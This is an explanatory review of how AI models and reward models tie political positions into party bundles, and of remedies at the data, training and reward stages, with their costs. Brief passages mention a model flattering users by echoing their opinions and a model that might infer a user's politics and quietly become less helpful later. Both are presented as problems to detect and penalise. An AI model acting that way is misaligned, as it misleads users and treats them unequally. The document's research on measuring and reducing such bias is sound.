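Party cues also save effort. A voter with no time to study trade policy can adopt the position of a party they trust, and may do better that way than by guessing. This works when the voter has chosen the party and can ignore it on issues they care about, but not when a model guesses the user's party from one opinion and fills in the rest without asking. Even a correct guess would be only a rough guide to the user's views. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats See Their Own Ideology and Their Party's*, which surveyed 5,103 adults in April 2026, found that only about a quarter of partisans placed themselves at the same point as their party on an 11-point scale.

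The last defence is that packages reduce the data needed. Low-rank personalised models need few choices from a new user because they represent people as differing in only a few ways. A package is a useful first guess if the model revises it quickly enough. Suppose a model assigns a 75% probability that a supporter of A also supports B, and people's choices match their opinions 75% of the time. If this user chooses the answer against B, the probability should fall to 50%, and after a second such choice to 25%. From a starting probability of 95%, it would take three such choices to fall below half, and from 100% it would never change.

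Reducing the amount of data needed in this way can also preserve an old party package. Freedman proposes tracking changes in society's values with little new data by periodically fitting new people to the same shared scoring rules. This works if people's new views are still mixtures of the old rules. If the parties rearrange their positions, as they did on abortion after the early 1970s, a few fixed rules may not be able to represent the new combinations, however many new people the developers survey.

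## What reduces bundling, and at what cost?

Some remedies weaken the links between a model's positions on different issues, while others make a model treat the two parties more equally but can leave those links unchanged. The table lists the main remedies by the stage at which developers could apply them.

| Stage | Remedy | Effect on bundling | Effect on lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Record which annotator made each choice | Makes it measurable | None |
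| Data | Ask about one issue at a time | Blocks one route into pooled reward models | None |
| Data | Offer answers that mix the parties' positions | Lets the model credit each position separately | None by itself |
| Training | Freeze neurons that many political topics share | Cuts spillover by a third or more | Little on the issue being trained |
| Training | Mix in generic examples | Shrinks shifts on other issues | Probably shrinks it too |
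| Reward | Give personalised models more dimensions | Allows more combinations of opinions | None |
| Reward | Score answers on separate written criteria | Depends on the criteria | Makes it adjustable |
| Reward | Reward equal treatment of the two sides | None by design | Reduces it |
| Simulated people | Give personas lasting disagreements with their party | Brings average correlations close to human ones | None by design |

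### Collecting better data

Recording which annotator made each choice makes bundling measurable but doesn't reduce it. Measuring it also requires enough choices from each person. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations in Community Alignment, compared with 6 in PRISM. If every conversation covered a different issue, the median annotator would cover 325 pairs of issues in Community Alignment and 15 in PRISM, or about 22 times as many pairs for roughly four times the work.

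When each question covers one issue, a reward model trained on annotators' pooled choices doesn't learn which opinions they hold together. But some questions have to cover several issues, such as two policies, A and B. If every answer supports both policies or neither, the reward model may learn to reward support for B when annotators only wanted A. Adding an answer that supports only A and another that supports only B solves this problem. Annotators who care only about A will then choose at random between the answer that supports both and the one that supports only A, so their choices won't raise the reward for supporting B.

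Developers usually have a model answer the same prompt several times independently, which rarely produces such varied answers. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model for several answers in a single request and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a religious answer makes another religious answer less likely. The method made traditional answers more common, and it raised the share of sets with an answer that emphasised economic and physical security from 30% to 53%.

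This variety makes people's preferences much easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o choose whichever answer best matched a given value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, they did so better than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. (The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from the answers, not whether people would like the result.)

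But more varied answers don't necessarily separate the issues. A model asked for diverse values could write one answer that is progressive on every issue and another that is traditional on all of them, so annotators would still be choosing between two bundles. Zhang and colleagues measured variety along one dimension of values at a time, so their results can't rule this out. To reduce bundling, developers would need to request specific combinations, such as an answer that supports gun control and opposes abortion.

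The form could also let annotators say that they can't decide. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. It would suit a cross-pressured annotator who has to choose between two party programmes. Ideally, the form would distinguish "I have strong objections to both" from "I don't mind".

Recruiting more cross-pressured people, or giving their answers more weight, can reduce bundling but make a personalised model less accurate. In the earlier crowd of 100, where opinions on A and B correlate at 0.375, developers could give each of the 30 cross-pressured people 1.6 times the usual weight and everyone else less. This can remove the correlation while keeping support for each policy at 60%. A pooled model would then be less likely to learn a package from answers that combine positions. But a personalised model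 could no longer use a person's view on A to predict their view on B, and would give everyone a 60% chance of supporting B. Its predictions would improve for cross-pressured people but get worse for everyone else and on average. Developers could instead recruit extra cross-pressured people to learn more about them, then weight the data so that they count only in proportion to their real share of the population.

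If an AI supplies most of the labels, developers can spend a limited budget for human labels on the people it predicts worst. Ding and colleagues estimate where those errors are by comparing the AI's predictions with those of three other models. If the AI gives a choice a probability of *p* and the other models give it an average of *m*, the estimated error is

$$m(1-p)^2 + (1-m)p^2$$

Ding and colleagues' method repeatedly requests the human label with the largest expected benefit, and can give extra weight to people whom the current labels represent poorly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, it recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of human labels would bring. Choosing the comparisons the AI was least certain about recovered only 40% to 49%. The study used synthetic preferences unrelated to political parties.

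The method could miss cross-pressured people if all the models share the same stereotype. Suppose 75% of A's supporters also support B, but every model estimates 95%. The estimated error would be 0.05, but the real error would average 0.23 across A's supporters and 0.90 among those who oppose B. The stronger the shared stereotype, the fewer human labels the method would collect to correct it. Setting aside part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons would help expose such errors.

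### Limiting spillover during training

Developers can also try to prevent training on one issue from changing a model's views on others. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind Community Alignment) did this by freezing the "general" political neurons, the ones that changed most during training on all six of their topics.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the original model on right-leaning answers about one topic. Training normally adjusts every weight to make the example answers more likely. They set these adjustments to zero for the general neurons, so the weights and biases on those neurons' outputs kept their original values while the rest of the model learned as usual. They then measured how far the model's positions on the other five topics had moved, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

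The table averages the published results over the six training topics. Each figure is a root-mean-square shift, which gives large movements extra weight.

| Model | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
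| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20% on average. For three of the four models, this figure matches the fall in points on the scale, such as 0.21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction was 33% to 40%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the neurons cut spillover to other topics by 49% when the model was trained on crime, but by only 8% when it was trained on science. The model still moved to the right on the topic it was trained on. Automatic scores for grammar and relevance barely changed.

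One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons account for most of the spillover. When the researchers went from considering the top 5% of most-changed neurons for each topic to the top 25%, spillover from crime in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.43 to 0.70. The larger frozen group includes every neuron in the smaller one, so freezing it should have blocked at least as much spillover. Perhaps freezing so many neurons forces the rest of the model to change more, including parts that also influence several topics.

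A simpler remedy is to mix unrelated examples into the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models on equal numbers of economics examples and ordinary helpful-assistant examples. The economics examples still push the model left or right, but the others reward it for continuing to behave like a general assistant, so a broad change of outlook should be less useful.

This worked much better for the right-leaning model, whose answers remained significantly shifted in only 2 of the 10 subjects outside economics. The left-leaning model kept about half of its original shift and remained significantly shifted in all 10. The generic answers may lean slightly left, which would counteract a shift to the right but not one to the left. Training a copy of the model on the generic examples alone would test this.

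Mixing in generic examples could shrink a model's shifts on other subjects without weakening the links between issues. If it halved the shift on economics as well, the same share of that shift would still carry over to the other subjects. Examples about those other subjects should work better than generic ones, because in the earlier model of shared features, judgements about issue B corrected the spillover from issue A.

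### Redesigning the reward

A personalised reward model with more dimensions can represent more combinations of opinions, but it needs more data about each person. With ten yes-or-no issues, a model like LoRe with four shared scoring functions can represent at most 176 of the 1,024 combinations, and one with six can represent at most 638. Representing all of them takes 11 functions, but developers must then estimate ten numbers per person, as many as there are issues, which removes the main advantage of sharing functions between people. Developers could compromise by keeping a few shared functions and adding a personal correction for each issue, which stays at zero until the person's choices justify changing it.

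Another option is to score answers on written criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in its experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The paper first estimated the weights from a model's rankings of answers, then changed selected weights by hand. It then picked the answer with the highest reward for each prompt and trained the model to imitate those answers.

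One study changed models' political lean by raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount. All three models tested moved to the right, including on political topics left out of the training data. This is useful for correcting a lean, but it works against separating the issues because it moves them all at once.

If each issue had its own criterion, scored independently of the others, the four-answer test would give an interaction of zero, as it does for any weighted sum. But general criteria for "liberal" and "conservative" arguments are shared across issues, so changing their weights affects scores on all of those issues. Criteria for individual issues would avoid this but require a much longer list, and developers still couldn't directly control anything missing from it.

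The same system includes a more promising tool for reducing bundling. To detect flattery, the researchers compared a model's answer with its answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Penalising the difference made the model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user liked it, even for a type of text left out of training. Developers could adapt this by removing a user's view on guns from a conversation, checking whether the model's answer about abortion changes, and penalising any change. This would directly discourage the model from treating one opinion as a sign of the other.

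### Why equal treatment can leave packages intact

Another approach rewards a model for treating the two political sides equally. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tested this with matched prompts about 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measures whether the two answers are equally fair in tone and framing, and the other measures how helpful they are. A model that hedges on everything can do well on the first score but not the second.

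Their training also uses two kinds of reward. For prompts about framing, a judge compares the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gives the highest reward to an answer midway between them. The judge multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so avoiding the question earns little. For the other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

After Qwen3-14B was trained on about 1,000 prompts, its score for consistent framing rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. The best of the other models in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%. Phan and colleagues also report that the trained model's policy preferences were somewhat more centrist, though they note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people want. And because a language model wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples, the trained model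 would learn to treat any imbalance between them as balanced.

Equal treatment places no limit on bundling. As before, let A+ and B+ be one party's positions, and A− and B− the other's. Swapping the parties turns A+B+ into A−B−, and A+B− into A−B+. Equal treatment therefore requires equal rewards within each of these pairs, but allows any difference between the pairs. The interaction from the four-answer test becomes

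$$\text{interaction} = 2\,[\,r(A^+B^+) - r(A^+B^-)\,]$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to an answer that follows either party on both of two issues, and 0 to an answer that follows a different party on each. It has no partisan lean, but its interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. A chatbot trained with it could describe both parties fairly and still never give an answer that matches the views of someone who agrees with each party on one issue.

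The companies' tests measure similar things. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation scores individual answers for five kinds of political bias. Anthropic's, also from 2025, pairs requests from opposing sides of a dispute and checks whether a model helps with both or declines both. The trained Qwen model scored 98% on Anthropic's test, up from 82%. As described, neither test measures whether a model's position on one issue depends on its position on another. A model that assumed every supporter of gun control was pro-choice could pass both tests if it also assumed every opponent was pro-life.

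Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which covers only single exchanges, could miss a model that infers a user's politics during an unrelated conversation and becomes less helpful many messages later.

### Giving simulated people their own opinions

To simulate annotators, Bang and colleagues designed personas that can have stable disagreements with their party. Besides the usual details, such as age and party, each persona has a random level of interest in politics and random priorities among six values, including tradition and security. Its description also states how its views differ from those of people with similar politics, for example that they are "noticeably more liberal" on regulating banks. Personas with little interest in politics have the most differences, and those with high interest have none.

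Bang and colleagues then raise the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that its answers are consistent. Finally, they adjust the answers to match published totals for each party's supporters. No individual's survey answers go into the personas.

In the next table, a correlation of 1 matches the human level. Excess error is error beyond the normal difference between two samples of real people. The last column gives the share of excess error that the redesigned personas remove, relative to the best alternative that answers about 90% as consistently as people do.

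| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues, basic personas | Same, redesigned personas | Excess error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, five policy areas | 1.73 | 1.10 | 48% |
| Qwen 3.8, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Qwen 3.8, federal spending | 1.58 | 0.91 | 32% |
| Gemma 4, five policy areas | 2.80 | 1.30 | 43% |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.03 | 66% |
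| Gemma 4, federal spending | 2.04 | 0.97 | 18% |

The average strength of the correlations is now close to the human level, but the pattern of which opinions go together still differs noticeably, since the redesign removed between a fifth and two thirds of the excess error. Part of the improvement in the correlations comes from matching the party totals, because the basic personas' figures are for unadjusted answers. But the disagreements also matter, since removing them on the first survey raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Replacing all the new traits with irrelevant details, such as hobbies, raised Qwen's error to 2.10.

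The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol. After adjustment for party totals, the method's error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for a reminder in the prompt that people often hold mixed views. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each stated disagreement to every question on the subject, so answers within a subject became too similar.

Another weakness is that none of the personas most interested in politics has a stated disagreement with their party, whereas nearly everyone in Groenendyk and colleagues' survey had at least one. A reward model trained on these personas might therefore learn that politically engaged people always agree with their party, and misjudge a committed activist who doesn't.

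### What the remedies cost

Linking choices by person creates a privacy risk, because a set of political opinions can identify someone even without a name. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators. If a dataset of that size recorded positions on ten yes-or-no issues, each possible combination would have an average of only 3.5 people, and many rare combinations would belong to a single person. Cross-pressured people would be the easiest to identify. European Union law also gives political opinions special protection as personal data. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing only correlations and by replacing names with random codes, since they only need to know that two choices came from the same person.

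The extra labels needn't be very expensive. Community Alignment paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a judgement takes two minutes, 1,000 people could each judge one pair of answers on ten issues for roughly $9,000 to $30,000. This would measure the correlation between each of the 45 pairs of issues with a margin of error of about ±0.06. That is precise enough to detect strong bundling but not weak bundling, since people's choices are less closely correlated than their opinions. Asking people directly for their positions would give a clearer result for the same money.

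Separating issues too thoroughly would remove connections that a model ought to have. For example, a model that learns a tax cut will raise less revenue than expected should also revise its prediction of the deficit. Freezing shared neurons might block this kind of learning as well as partisan spillover, and Zhang and colleagues' tests don't distinguish the two. Personalised models also need real correlations to make sensible first guesses about new users.

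Most of these remedies also depend on someone deciding which issues count as separate. Bang and colleagues' personas need a named list of issues, because a stated disagreement doesn't carry over to issues that the description leaves out. The general neurons depend on which six topics the researchers compared, and some of those topics overlap. If developers treat "social issues" as a single subject, they will hide everyone who supports same-sex marriage but opposes abortion. If they split the subject too finely, they may classify a reasonable connection between issues as partisan. Having people from both parties judge which issues are unrelated would make the choice fairer, but the two groups may disagree about the connections that matter most.
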